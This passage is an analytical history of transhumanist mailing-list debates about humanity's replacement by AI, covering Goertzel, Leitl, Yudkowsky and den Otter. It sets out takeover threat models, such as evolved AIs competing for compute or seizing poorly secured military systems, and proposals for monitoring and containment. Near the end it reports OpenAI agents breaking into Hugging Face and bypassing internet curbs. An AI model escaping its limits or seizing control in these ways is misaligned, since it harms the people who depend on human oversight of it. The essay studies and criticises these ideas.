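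They also disagreed about speed. In October 2000 Yudkowsky had told the Extropians that Goertzel imagined an AI that would slowly grow more intelligent within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the change would be very rapid, or at least that they should design for that possibility.

### Joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) drew on SL4 discussions to turn these arguments into a philosophy. He began by predicting that humanity's time as "Kings of the Earth" was almost certainly ending, unless people destroyed themselves or their technology first. He used "transcension", a word borrowed from Damien Broderick, to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind. The Singularity would be a very fast transcension, but a slow one might be thousands of years away.

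Goertzel looked for a value general enough to apply to minds unlike ours and started with happiness. But a universe that maximised only happiness might consist of one endless orgasm, with no thought or life. To rule that out, he added growth, an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Humans are far from maximally happy, he observed, so "we are basically begging to be transcended". If joy and growth were the only values, the human race would probably not survive, and unhappy minds might be painlessly killed to make room for better ones. So he added choice, and called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

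Goertzel wrote that choice was "not an absolute commandment", so it protects people only up to a point. When two beings want incompatible things, his principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. For example, a village might want to keep its valley while a superintelligence wants to turn the valley into computing machinery. The principle would favour the superintelligence if it would be far happier and more creative than the villagers. Goertzel said that the three values would need weighting against each other but gave no weights, so the essay doesn't show how much the villagers' refusal should count.

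Goertzel considered a stricter version in which choice comes first and growth and joy only settle conflicts. He liked it less because everyone might then retire to a private video game and stay there unhappily forever. Even this version would not save the villagers, since they are in a conflict and growth and joy would settle it.

Rafal Smigrodzki, another SL4 member, had proposed a more abstract test for a moral system: "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel thought this came close to his own principle, because accepting rules requires a community of beings with wills. Smigrodzki later dropped the requirement of acceptance and asked only that rules achieve their own stated goals. Goertzel noticed that this allowed systems that only a psychopath would adopt. But requiring acceptance does not protect humans much either if most of the minds accepting the rules are machines.

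### Why survival did not come first

Goertzel discussed what he called Human Preservationism, the view that the human race should be preserved even if every human wanted to become something else. He knew of no serious transhumanist who held this view, which makes it easy to criticize. Most people who want humanity to survive want to let people stay human if they prefer to, without forcing anyone.

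Philip Sutton, who read an early draft, complained that the essay left out the value of preserving what already exists. Goertzel admitted that preservation did not matter much to him. He was attached to his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix CDs, but saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He thought the universe was probably large enough for both old and new things, but he would choose growth if it ever filled up.

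He also had a technical reason, which was that an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself may lose some of its principles. He expected specific rules to go first, and he put "Don't kill humans" in the same class as "Don't eat yellow snow". Yudkowsky hoped to preserve what is humane in human nature, but Goertzel thought this was too messy to last. (Yudkowsky had told him that an earlier draft did not do his theory justice.) Goertzel expected abstract principles to last longer, especially if they were "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many different systems from many starting points.

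Goertzel called this an intuition and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying programs. Even if it were correct, it would not help people much. He thought a lust for power would also survive repeated rewriting, because it too is simple and abstract. A machine could also keep valuing joy, growth and choice forever while applying those values almost entirely to other machines.

His remaining argument was that growth is in harmony with the universe, a point he credited to Jef Albright on SL4. Keeping humanity forever seemed to him to go against a universe in which "the old gives way to the new". This shows at most that human survival may take effort, since the universe also tends towards disorder and few people conclude that they ought to increase disorder.

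Goertzel then described what he called the "Tao of Speciecide". Borrowing Nietzsche's idea of a good death, he imagined a species that recognises its time has come and gracefully chooses to end itself. He later said that he was being "intentionally outrageous" to counterbalance what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humans, and that in his heart he did not want humanity to do this for any reason.

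### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

One of the two serious options Goertzel saw for the future was an "AI Buddha", a machine that would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. He wanted to build the principle into its design as well as teach it. Novamente, for example, consisted of many semi-autonomous software agents that made their own choices. He proposed rewarding the processes that invented concepts when they produced new patterns and pleasant feelings. A program could pursue novelty this way, but letting its parts choose for themselves does not make the whole program respect anyone else's choices.

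"AI Big Brother" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and designed to stay as it was. It would keep the peace and stop anyone developing dangerous technology, perhaps by scanning brains around the world for thoughts about self-modifying AI. Within those limits life could be very good, with cheap energy, excellent medicine and small city-states for people of similar tastes. The machine might also study transcension slowly with selected scientists, and would go ahead with it only if it and the vast majority of humans agreed. Goertzel disliked the idea but thought it might be the best option if nobody could work out how self-improving AI would behave. He worried that some power bloc would build it to serve its own interests.

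Goertzel leaned towards AI Buddha, which he considered riskier. He proposed experimenting with simpler AI first, explaining the findings to the public and then choosing. It would be easier to win people over with a guarantee that anyone who wished could go on living on Earth as before, but he doubted that anybody could honestly give one. He therefore chose to persuade people to accept the risk, rather than lie about it or go ahead against most people's will.

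This improves on Moravec's view and on Yudkowsky's in 1999. But the same essay says AI has a practical advantage over genetic changes to human nature, because a small group can build AI and transform the world even if most people object, whereas the genetic changes would need people's cooperation. Even a majority vote would not mean that those who voted against it had consented, and they would face the same danger as everyone else.

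### Whether Goertzel was a successionist

Goertzel wrote that he did not know whether it was best "in a general sense" for humanity to survive, though he had a very strong personal bias in favour of its survival and would never act against his own species. But he thought leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was "a lot more important" than whether the human race continued for millions of years.

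Goertzel was therefore a qualified successionist. He would have accepted the end of humanity if people chose it and the minds that followed were joyful and growing, but he did not call it desirable in itself. He also did not share the readiness of de Garis's Cosmists to sacrifice billions of unwilling people for a greater mind. His principle counts against killing people who want to live but doesn't rule it out, so he was closer to the Cosmists than his affection for humanity suggests.

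### Metaqualia, Hagen and Wilson

Other SL4 members cared less about human survival than Goertzel did. He gave the example of Metaqualia, a pseudonymous member, and summed up Metaqualia's ideal as an "eternal orgasm" that did not much appeal to him. That summary is an opponent's joke, and few direct statements of such views from SL4 are easy to find, so it is unclear how many members agreed.

A clearer exchange took place in autumn 2004, after Bostrom told the list about his essay on how evolution might lead to a future without anything people enjoy. On 1 October, Michael Wilson quoted and answered Sebastian Hagen, who did not see why love, humour, art and friendship should be relevant to the value of human life. Hagen wanted to pursue whatever had objective moral relevance and, like Yudkowsky in 1999, gave no weight to the possibility that nothing had any. Hagen thought one of the first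 things he might do after uploading was turn himself into a mind that was all work and no fun. He also asked what right people had to call a society morally worthless when they could not understand it.

If Hagen was right, one of the main reasons to fear human extinction disappears, though he did not call for it. He complained that protecting human pleasures would make minds slower at solving problems. Wilson asked what else human life consisted of. He agreed that minds without human subjectivity would be more efficient, but thought this made Hagen's plan dangerous, because such minds could end up filling the universe with selfish copies of themselves. As for slower problem-solving, he replied, "From the perspective of the majority of humanity, why should we care?" He saw no hurry if people had dealt with the competition.

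Wilson also told Hagen that it was a confusion to expect the universe itself to contain preferences for thinking beings to discover. The same objection applies to Goertzel's universal attractors. Goertzel could answer that he never claimed the universe has preferences, only that some patterns tend to spread and last, but then their spread is no evidence that they are good. In the same post Wilson rejected creating a Singularity just to see what happens, and argued that those who might decide humanity's fate must first establish what future people want and find a way to check that they will get it.

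### From the "Scary Idea" to 2025

Goertzel kept joy, growth and choice as his central values in his 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto*. His arguments with the Singularity Institute became more about danger. In October that year he attacked what he called its "Scary Idea". The LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* quotes him as saying he had to reconstruct the argument himself. In his version, an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly design will probably become superhuman very quickly. It will probably not keep humans around, because most possible minds do not fit complex and fragile human values. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

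In January 2012 Goertzel debated the matter with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with whether the two agreed about logic and probability. Muehlhauser had seen Goertzel tweet a line by William S. Burroughs that called rational thought a failed experiment, and Goertzel explained that he did not agree with it. One reader on LessWrong complained that being "in tune with the Cosmos" might mean nothing, and accused Goertzel of assuming that an intelligent machine would avoid certain goals because they were stupid. The complaint is rude, but it points to a gap already present in Goertzel's 2004 essay, between what tends to arise in the universe and what would be good for people.

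But Goertzel had not given up on the idea of Big Brother. In a paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* issue on the Singularity, he asked whether humanity should build a "Global AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same title, Goertzel (2015) granted that the arguments for existential risk had "some logical foundation", but objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treated a possible catastrophe as a likely one. He also thought the dangers they described were those of one kind of machine, which maximises a fixed reward. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence, in which a mind keeps transforming itself along with its surroundings. This account avoids the machine that turns the universe into paperclips because its goal never changes. But a mind whose goals keep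 changing may also stop caring about people, as Goertzel had argued in 2001. By 2015 he had moved towards Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would advance, and expected the step from human-level AI to the Singularity to take well under 16 years.

Goertzel's 2025 essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. Goertzel argued that a mind's values depend heavily on how people build and raise it, and that open, decentralised development for beneficial purposes would give the best chance of a good outcome. He and Yudkowsky had almost swapped positions since 2001, when Yudkowsky was confident that a well-made AI would keep its friendliness and Goertzel thought that starting conditions hardly mattered in the long run. Goertzel's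 later optimism depends on starting conditions, but he has not explained how the effects of a good upbringing would last to the ninety-ninth generation.

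## The opponents: enhance people first, and do not treat replacement as fate

Some of the firmest opponents of Goertzel and Yudkowsky wanted to become posthuman themselves and did not want machines to do it in their place. Eugene Leitl, whose main interest was molecular circuitry, wanted people to become uploads before anyone started a self-improving AI. Den Otter put his own survival first and refused to live at the mercy of any mind greater than his. Samantha Atkins hoped that people and their machines would develop together, and thought that ending humanity instead of transforming it was "as bad as it gets".

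### Leitl's window of vulnerability

On 7 March 2002 Leitl called AI inevitable in the long run. He objected not to AI as such, but to building a seed AI during a "window of high vulnerability", while humanity still consisted of slow-thinking people who all lived on one planet and depended on its ecosystem. When Samantha Atkins asked how anyone would know that the window had closed, he answered that there should be between a few million and a billion uploads, preferably living off Earth.

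Leitl feared that AI would come first, and on 1 May 2001 he explained why. Computer hardware was improving much faster than programmers' ability to use it, so the world's networks would contain more and more wasted capacity. Somebody might breed a program that used this capacity well, then release it on purpose or by accident. People could then die as "a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". Uploading would take longer because the brain has no tidy design to copy, so engineers would have to imitate its neurons in detail. The first uploads would also be slower and use more power than an AI that had evolved on the same hardware. Leitl did not expect gradual improvements to living brains to help either. In September 2000 he had predicted that within 20 to 30 years computers would be powerful enough to breed an AI from scratch, while brain implants would have made hardly any progress.

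Leitl (2000) saw the greatest danger in evolutionary methods and thought an evolved AI extremely unlikely to be friendly. Two days later he described how the first AI on the network might make altered copies of itself. Because copying is much faster than adding computers, the copies would immediately run short of computing power and compete for it, and a copy would gain nothing by sparing people. Leitl argued that researchers who study the tobacco mosaic virus don't worry about its rights, and that such minds would be further above humans in complexity than humans are above viruses.

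By March 2002 Leitl had turned this into a general rule. He argued that nobody can have an AI that is both powerful and docile, because strategies that evolve against each other are unpredictable. His reasoning covers only machines that evolved in competition, and a powerful machine built another way might be more predictable. But the training methods of the 2020s, which owe little to evolution, also produce systems that their builders can't fully predict, so his worry applies beyond evolved machines.

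On 30 August 2000 Leitl also wrote that people react too slowly to control advanced weapons, so armies would remove them from control. A new rivalry between Europe, North America and Asia would provide the incentive. An AI that felt threatened could then take over military and civil systems, which he thought would be easy because their security was so poor. He found the *Terminator* films unrealistic because they still had human survivors so late in the war.

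### What Leitl proposed

Colin Hales asked for details, and on 10 March 2002 Leitl posted a list of proposals. Researchers would run evolutionary experiments only on machines with no network connection and wipe them before using them for anything else. Engineers would harden the Internet with provably secure protocols, pay hackers to find the holes, and install hardware that could shut parts of the network down. Nobody would make an AI smarter than a chimp or a dog for the time being. Somebody would keep track of AI researchers, sales of computer clusters, and what the buyers did with them. Money would go into uploading and into self-replicating machines for settling space.

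Once uploading worked, a small first group of uploads would act as regulators and bring in as many other people as possible. The restrictions would then end. Leitl claimed only that this would lower the risk during the dangerous years, and admitted he didn't like half of it.

Dan Clemmensen replied the same day that the defences would come too late. He thought there were far too many computer scientists to monitor, that a bureaucracy big enough to try would be open to corruption, and that any office building or computer shop could become a cluster. He also thought some of the defences were dangerous, since a program clever enough to recognise an emerging AI might be close to becoming one. Samantha Atkins objected on principle that freedom mattered more than tracking everybody who might be "a little scary". Leitl answered her that governments regulated recombinant DNA research, and severely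 regulated work with dangerous pathogens, but the science still advanced.

That comparison was weaker in 2002 than it is now. Inspectors can visit a pathogen laboratory, but a programmer in 2002 seemed to need little more than a computer. In the 2020s, companies have trained the most capable models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, which would make Leitl's register of clusters much more practical than Clemmensen supposed. In June 2002 Leitl had already dismissed the idea that a loner could build a superintelligence without leaving a trace as wildly optimistic. He also suggested breaking up monopolies and making software vendors liable for insecure products. Rafal Smigrodzki, who leaned towards Yudkowsky's answer to Leitl that month, doubted that this would slow anything. He thought that breaking up monopolies would encourage invention, and pointed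 out that most AI researchers said they meant to work on local machines.

The bigger difficulty was time. In September 2000, Leitl thought a large, well-funded project could produce realistic computer models of individual nematode worms in 10 to 15 years, then move on through fruit flies and mice to humans. Capable AI came before uploads, as he had feared, and in 2026 nobody is close to uploading a mouse. His plan would have required the whole world to keep AI below the level of a chimp for decades longer than he expected.

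Leitl's treatment of people who refused to upload is also hard to reconcile with his opposition to replacement. He would have offered the Amish a choice, then forcibly uploaded those who refused, erased their memory of it and let them believe life was going on as before. He admitted this was "ethically iffy". In his 2001 post he considered telling such people afterwards what had happened and giving them a day or two to decide whether to end their lives. Forced uploading may be kinder than letting them die when faster minds rebuild the planet, but it would still have overridden the wishes of people who wanted to remain flesh and blood.

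Leitl also expected that a "mature" upload would have edited itself extensively, would think a thousand to a million times faster than a person, and could compete with evolved AIs. By 2001 he was predicting that uploads and AIs would become indistinguishable. He acknowledged that everyone else would depend on the uploads' "posthuman kindness", and that the most advanced uploads might grow impatient and not wait. His programme therefore required trusting the first people who stopped being human instead of trusting a machine. One reason to prefer this is that those people would at least begin with human attachments. Yudkowsky gave those attachments little weight because human minds had not evolved to survive being rebuilt, and he trusted a well-designed AI more than he trusted himself.

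### The "nuclear threat"

In a post he titled *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (29 September 2000) quoted Leitl as saying that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if there was convincing evidence of a threat. Leitl had compared himself to the Peacers, the rulers in a Vinge novel who suppress advanced technology. He was describing what he thought a government should do about a laboratory that was about to end the world, not threatening anyone on the list.

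Leitl based this on a comparison of mistakes. If he was wrong, there would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen". If they were wrong, everyone would die, along with any aliens in the path of what they had made. Suppose a strike kills 50 researchers and there are 6 billion people to protect. Counting only bodies, the strike is worthwhile if it removes a risk of extinction greater than:

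50 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 120 million

Hardly any ambitious laboratory could prove that its risk was lower than that. On 2 October Finney listed four things that would have to happen before an evolving AI killed everybody. The method would have to work, and the AI would have to improve itself without getting stuck, want to wipe people out, and be able to do it. He thought each step doubtful and told Leitl that he would have to be "awfully sure" of himself to act on such a chain. Finney's doubts are a good reason to distrust the arithmetic, but if each of the four steps had an even chance, the total would still be about 6 per cent, which is far more than one in 120 million.

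Yudkowsky's better objection was that other people could apply the same reasoning. On 1 October he wrote that under Leitl's rule anyone who distrusted uploads could kill the people working on them, and that he himself would be entitled to kill Leitl for slowing AI down. Leitl replied that he had never claimed to be exempt, and that he wouldn't exclude a solution just because it was unpopular. His reply is consistent, but it doesn't make the rule any safer, because if every faction bombed the research it feared most, probably no one would develop the uploads Leitl wanted either.

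Yudkowsky's alternative was to trust the engineers, who he thought were mostly benevolent. Robin Hanson compared this with Yudkowsky's remark a week earlier doubting that the "Earthweb", an imagined network of cooperating human minds, would be benevolent all the time. Yudkowsky answered that he might trust a mature Earthweb to make one decision correctly. But the builders of the first superintelligence would also make a single decision for everyone, with no chance to correct it.

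Leitl soon proposed milder measures. According to a post by Brian Atkins, when Atkins pointed out that no "Turing Police" existed to stop AI research, Leitl replied that perhaps there should be one, but that he saw no relevant threat for two or three decades. On 3 October Leitl argued that heavy policing would soon do more harm than good by provoking rebellion. He still expected some enforcement to be violent, but he wanted no regulation of AI below a threshold of danger and hoped researchers would write their own rules.

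### Den Otter, Mars and the life raft

Den Otter's case was simpler and more selfish. On 25 March 1999 he told Yudkowsky that the only acceptable Singularity was one in which "you personally transcend". He preferred no Singularity at all to living at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", whether these had begun as machines or as other people. When Yudkowsky asked how he could be so certain that morality was subjective, den Otter answered that staying alive was a good decision whether it was subjective or objective, if only because it gave a person time to think about such questions. He said that if objective morality required him to die, he would ignore it.

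He concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could transcend himself. He wanted to be somewhere else when the trouble started, and suggested a Mars colony that could sustain people for at least ten years while they continued research on uploading.

Yudkowsky answered within hours, "We're all in this together." He thought there was effectively no chance that some people would be saved while others died, because anyone whose self survived the change would not kill his fellow humans. This holds for people who are already kind, but den Otter was offering himself as an exception. An egoist could become a Power, remain himself and see no reason to spare anybody.

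Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he reasoned from egoism's own premises. If only one person can become a Power, he argued, everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else, and each person's chance of winning starts at one in six billion. He also asked why he should help build a Mars colony if only den Otter was going to transcend. Den Otter had a partial answer. When Michael Lorrey asked him that day whom he trusted, he said no one, and that people should therefore pool their money and knowledge in a group whose members all transcend at the same moment. But the group would need a way to stop any member from going first, and in March 2000 Yudkowsky argued that this was impossible because each improvement makes the next one faster. The first member to pull slightly ahead would keep pulling ahead, and would see the need to take control before somebody else did.

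Max More rejected the premise behind the contest. Yudkowsky's post of 1 August 1999 quotes him as thinking total control undesirable even if he held it himself, because even superintelligent beings should benefit from exchange. Den Otter found it hard to imagine why a being that could redesign itself at will would need anyone.

In July 1999 den Otter accused Yudkowsky of punching holes in a sinking ship instead of building a life raft. Yudkowsky liked the first half of the comparison but answered, "There is no life raft," and said humanity could only hope to learn to breathe water. He gave den Otter at most a 1 per cent chance of being among the first half-dozen uploads, and an AI at least a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, so he considered it ten times better to work on AI. When den Otter asked whether he would step into a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten, Yudkowsky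 said he would if the alternative was a 1 per cent chance of survival.

The comparison leaves out the option of building neither for a while. Yudkowsky excluded it because he believed humanity was about to destroy itself with nanotechnology. In January 2000 den Otter answered that years or even decades might pass before anyone used nanotech weapons in a full-scale war. That might leave time to build space colonies or improve human brains, so AI was not the only option. He called AI "just a relatively 'easy' way out" and saw a strong element of defeatism in it.

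### Thirty per cent

In the March 1999 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The forum question *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes more of the passage than den Otter did. Yudkowsky said his hurry had nothing to do with the meaning of life, and that for an altruist the Singularity could as well come in ten thousand years. But he thought that the longer it took, the more likely people were to wipe themselves out first. He expected them to do it by "nanowar", a war fought with molecular machines, some of which might copy themselves until they had consumed everything living (the "grey goo" of the thread titles).

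| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | 2003 | Before 2015 | Has not happened, and nobody has such weapons |
| Seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 | Has not happened, but AI now does part of AI research |
| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 | Nobody has uploaded a person |

The technologies arrived in a different order from the one Yudkowsky predicted. Molecular weapons barely advanced, while AI became good enough at research that the AI company Anthropic rated its own model as leading about a quarter of the work on its successors, under human supervision (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, September 2026). Surviving to 2026 doesn't prove that a 30 per cent chance of survival was too low an estimate, because people can survive a real 70 per cent risk by luck.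 But the missed dates count heavily against the forecast, because the weapon that was supposed to make delay fatal does not exist. Den Otter had told Yudkowsky that he overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated Powers, and den Otter was right about nanotechnology. His own plan for a refuge has fared no better than Yudkowsky's timetable, since nobody has yet travelled to Mars.

A calculation shows how much depended on the danger of waiting. In July 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50 per cent. Suppose that a war would kill everyone with a probability of 1 per cent a year, and that people wait ten years while they work on making AI safe. The chance that they are still there at the end is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the work raises the chance of a benevolent AI from 50 per cent to a little over 55. If the yearly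 risk is 10 per cent, only 35 per cent of such worlds survive the wait, and even perfect safety at the end would not make up for it. Yudkowsky's haste made sense at something like the second figure. At the first, Leitl and den Otter had the better case for delay. (The sum leaves out everyone who would die of old age in those ten years, a loss that weighed on both Leitl and Yudkowsky.)

### What follows if it is going to happen anyway

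Moravec, de Garis and Yudkowsky wanted very different successors, but all told their critics that somebody would build one regardless. Moravec pointed to the profit in each small improvement, and de Garis to consumers and rival armies. Yudkowsky said the dynamics of technology and intelligence would determine how the Singularity came about, and that it was "not a policy decision". Their opponents mostly agreed with the forecast. Leitl accepted it, and Samantha Atkins wanted to guide what was going to develop "in any case". Since people on both sides shared the forecast but drew opposite conclusions from it, they must also have been relying on something else.

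Even if replacement is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. Everyone alive will die, and doctors don't treat this as a point in favour of death. In 1999 Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a Singularity would happen from whether it would be good. He was sure that one would come if humanity survived, but gave only even odds that it would be benevolent. Moravec didn't separate these questions when he advised people to bow out. The forecast of replacement also combines two predictions, that machines more intelligent than people will exist and that people will disappear. The first could come true without the second, and most of the evidence on the lists, such as falling computer prices and military competition, bears only on the first.

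Resistance would be pointless only if the same machines were going to arrive at the same time, with the same effects, whatever anyone did. Yudkowsky told den Otter that he couldn't steer a car by shooting out its tyres. Den Otter answered that he could slow it down, and Yudkowsky conceded this but asked whether ten years or twenty really mattered. The extra decade matters a good deal if people use it to find out how to make the machine safe. On 28 September 2000 Leitl wrote that giving up a technology would not last, but that speeding up some technologies while holding back others "might" save people, and he stressed the "might".

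Resistance can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to defend his own project. When den Otter complained in March 2000 that a 10 to 70 per cent chance of success was a poor bet, Yudkowsky answered that it was the best chance his actions could affect, and that this was all he cared about. Someone who gave a campaign to delay AI a 10 per cent chance of success could defend it the same way.

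The builders believed that their own choices made a difference, so they could not consistently argue that no individual's choice does. Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* to help in "the navigation of the possible futures", which implies that there is more than one to choose from. In October 2000 he also said that he would watch how his AI behaved, and go ahead once it was clearly more altruistic than its programmers and had changed its own design without losing its friendliness. A programmer who can wait for that result can also wait longer. De Garis kept building partly out of awe at making something godlike, a motive that doesn't depend on whether others will build it.

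The inevitability argument is partly right. A laboratory that stops while its rivals continue loses its influence and may hardly change the outcome, so every laboratory has a motive to go on, even if all of them would prefer a general halt. But a general halt would then be in everyone's interest, and the obstacle is getting people to agree to one and keep to it.

AI companies can pause development, at least briefly. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By 25 September it had paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also dropped a release planned for October, according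 to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. So at least one company has given up an advantage for the sake of safety, but only after its own systems misbehaved, and its competitors did not all stop with it. On 30 September, 9to5Google (September 2026) reported Google's new flagship model in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

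Agreement between rivals has gone less far. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own, as ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. In February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary, according to MercoPress (September 2026) in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, and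 the United States and China have agreed only to talk. At the start of October 2026 no binding agreement limited how fast anyone could develop AI. This supports Moravec and de Garis on the strength of competition, but it is weak evidence that governments could not slow development, because they have hardly tried. President Trump was making a choice when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted by CBS News (September 2026) in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

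## Would a world of machines without humans be worth having?

Even if machines surpassed people at everything people do and no humans remained, the machines' ability wouldn't settle whether this was a good world, because a mind could be very good at getting what it wants without wanting anything worthwhile. A Cosmist and a Terran could agree about everything the machines can do and still disagree about whether the universe was better or worse for the change.

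How humanity ends is a different question from what the universe is like afterwards. A plague that killed everyone in a week would cause suffering and take decades from people's lives, while a free decision by everyone to have no children would shorten nobody's life. Some philosophers think suffering and early death are all that can be bad about extinction, so they see nothing wrong with the childless ending. Others also count the loss of everything that would have existed. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be a terrible crime. Derek Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild.

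The second group regards extinction as the greater loss, but is also the easiest for successionists to persuade. If extinction is so bad because it ends happiness, knowledge and art, machines might prevent that loss by supplying all three. Bostrom's usual definition of an existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. So two people can both promise to prevent human extinction while one works towards a future that horrifies the other.

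### Whether anybody would be there

Machines might do brilliant work and feel nothing. Bostrom described how such a world could arise in *The Future of Human Evolution*, the 2004 essay behind the exchange between Wilson and Hagen on SL4. He imagined uploads competing for work. An upload can hire a specialised module to do arithmetic, and it may then find it cheaper to hire modules for other kinds of thinking too. Uploads that keep a whole human mind running pay for functions they hardly use and lose out to those that don't. In the end the modules trade only with each other, and nobody is left for them to serve. This could happen without any machine rebelling. In Bostrom's other scenario, minds may stay conscious but give up humour, love and play, because these bring no competitive advantage.

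In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that the permanent loss of consciousness would be "maybe a total loss". He thought that any system clever enough to outcompete humans might be bound to be conscious too, but that consciousness might instead come with only a few ways of processing information, in which case AIs could lack it. He noted that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, since brain waves may only be how neurons happen to produce consciousness.

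A successionist can answer that some things are good even if nobody experiences them. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça came close to this view in a 2024 paper about preparing artificial successors in case a catastrophe kills everyone. Erler's commentary on their paper, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), notes that they seem to allow that a successor could continue a particular person's life without any subjective experience. Erler found this strange but coherent. On one well-known theory, a person survives if enough of their memories, beliefs and desires carry over, and a machine might have all of these without feeling anything. If knowledge, friendship or getting what one wants can be good without being felt, such a machine might even have a good life.

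Erler doubted that many people would want a world without consciousness. He asked who would choose extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano superbly or finished the sleeper's novel, if nobody would ever consciously read it. He also imagined a world of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, advancing every field with no conscious observer. These examples show what people want for themselves, but they don't prove that an unwitnessed world is worthless. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Moore later gave up this view, and replacing eight billion people with such a world would require more confidence in its value than he had.

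A world of conscious machines could also be worse than an empty one, because minds that can feel can suffer. Builders can't find out whether a machine is conscious by asking it, because a program trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Erler concluded that anyone who takes Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal seriously needs ways to test a machine for consciousness, but no such test is generally accepted.

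### How much has to be passed on

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a world of machines would not be worth having just because the machines were conscious. By then he no longer expected a superintelligence to work out the right values for itself, and he claimed that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth.

He supported this by imagining minds that each lacked one human value. A mind with every human value except boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted human feelings but didn't care whether they matched reality might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that put no value on experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind was possible.

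Trying new things is useful to any clever mind, but Yudkowsky thought most possible minds, unlike people, would stop wanting novelty once it stopped being useful. A machine whose goal was to eat at the best restaurant in town might try fifty, calculate that further searching wasn't worthwhile, and eat at the same one every night forever, while a person would tire of it. A machine devoted to science would keep exploring for as long as new knowledge served its goal, so its world might take a very long time to become dull.

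Yudkowsky would have welcomed a galaxy of beings whose life stories he could never understand. But he objected to people who said they would accept any future at all while imagining only attractive ones, such as exotic civilisations, and never a galaxy that a machine had turned into paperclips. He argued that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and that a machine without it has no reason to make the universe varied or surprising.

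This is a good argument against leaving everything to chance, but it doesn't show how much detail the machines must inherit. Yudkowsky was sometimes less demanding. In *In Praise of Boredom* he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most harm, and suggested that people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved "just these few things". It would be much easier to pass on three values than the whole of human morality. Alexander suspected that music is a by-product of how the brain works, so successors might well lack it. But a world of curious, affectionate minds without music would still contain much of value. A machine that learns from human writing is also unlikely to lack exactly one value, as the minds in these thought experiments do, though it may not act on the values it has read about.

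### Hanson on strange descendants

Robin Hanson thinks people have always faced a future with unfamiliar values. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he called on people to free "our artificial descendants" to choose what they will become. "Mind children" is Moravec's phrase, which Finney defended in 2001. Hanson went further, calling AIs "literally our descendants" and writing that an instinct to fight them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a critical blog post, quotes the passage.

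The appeal to evolution doesn't help his argument much. AIs have no human genes, and even if culture counts as inheritance, natural selection determines only what spreads, not what is worth having. People who use contraception, for example, rarely feel that evolution obliges them to have more children.

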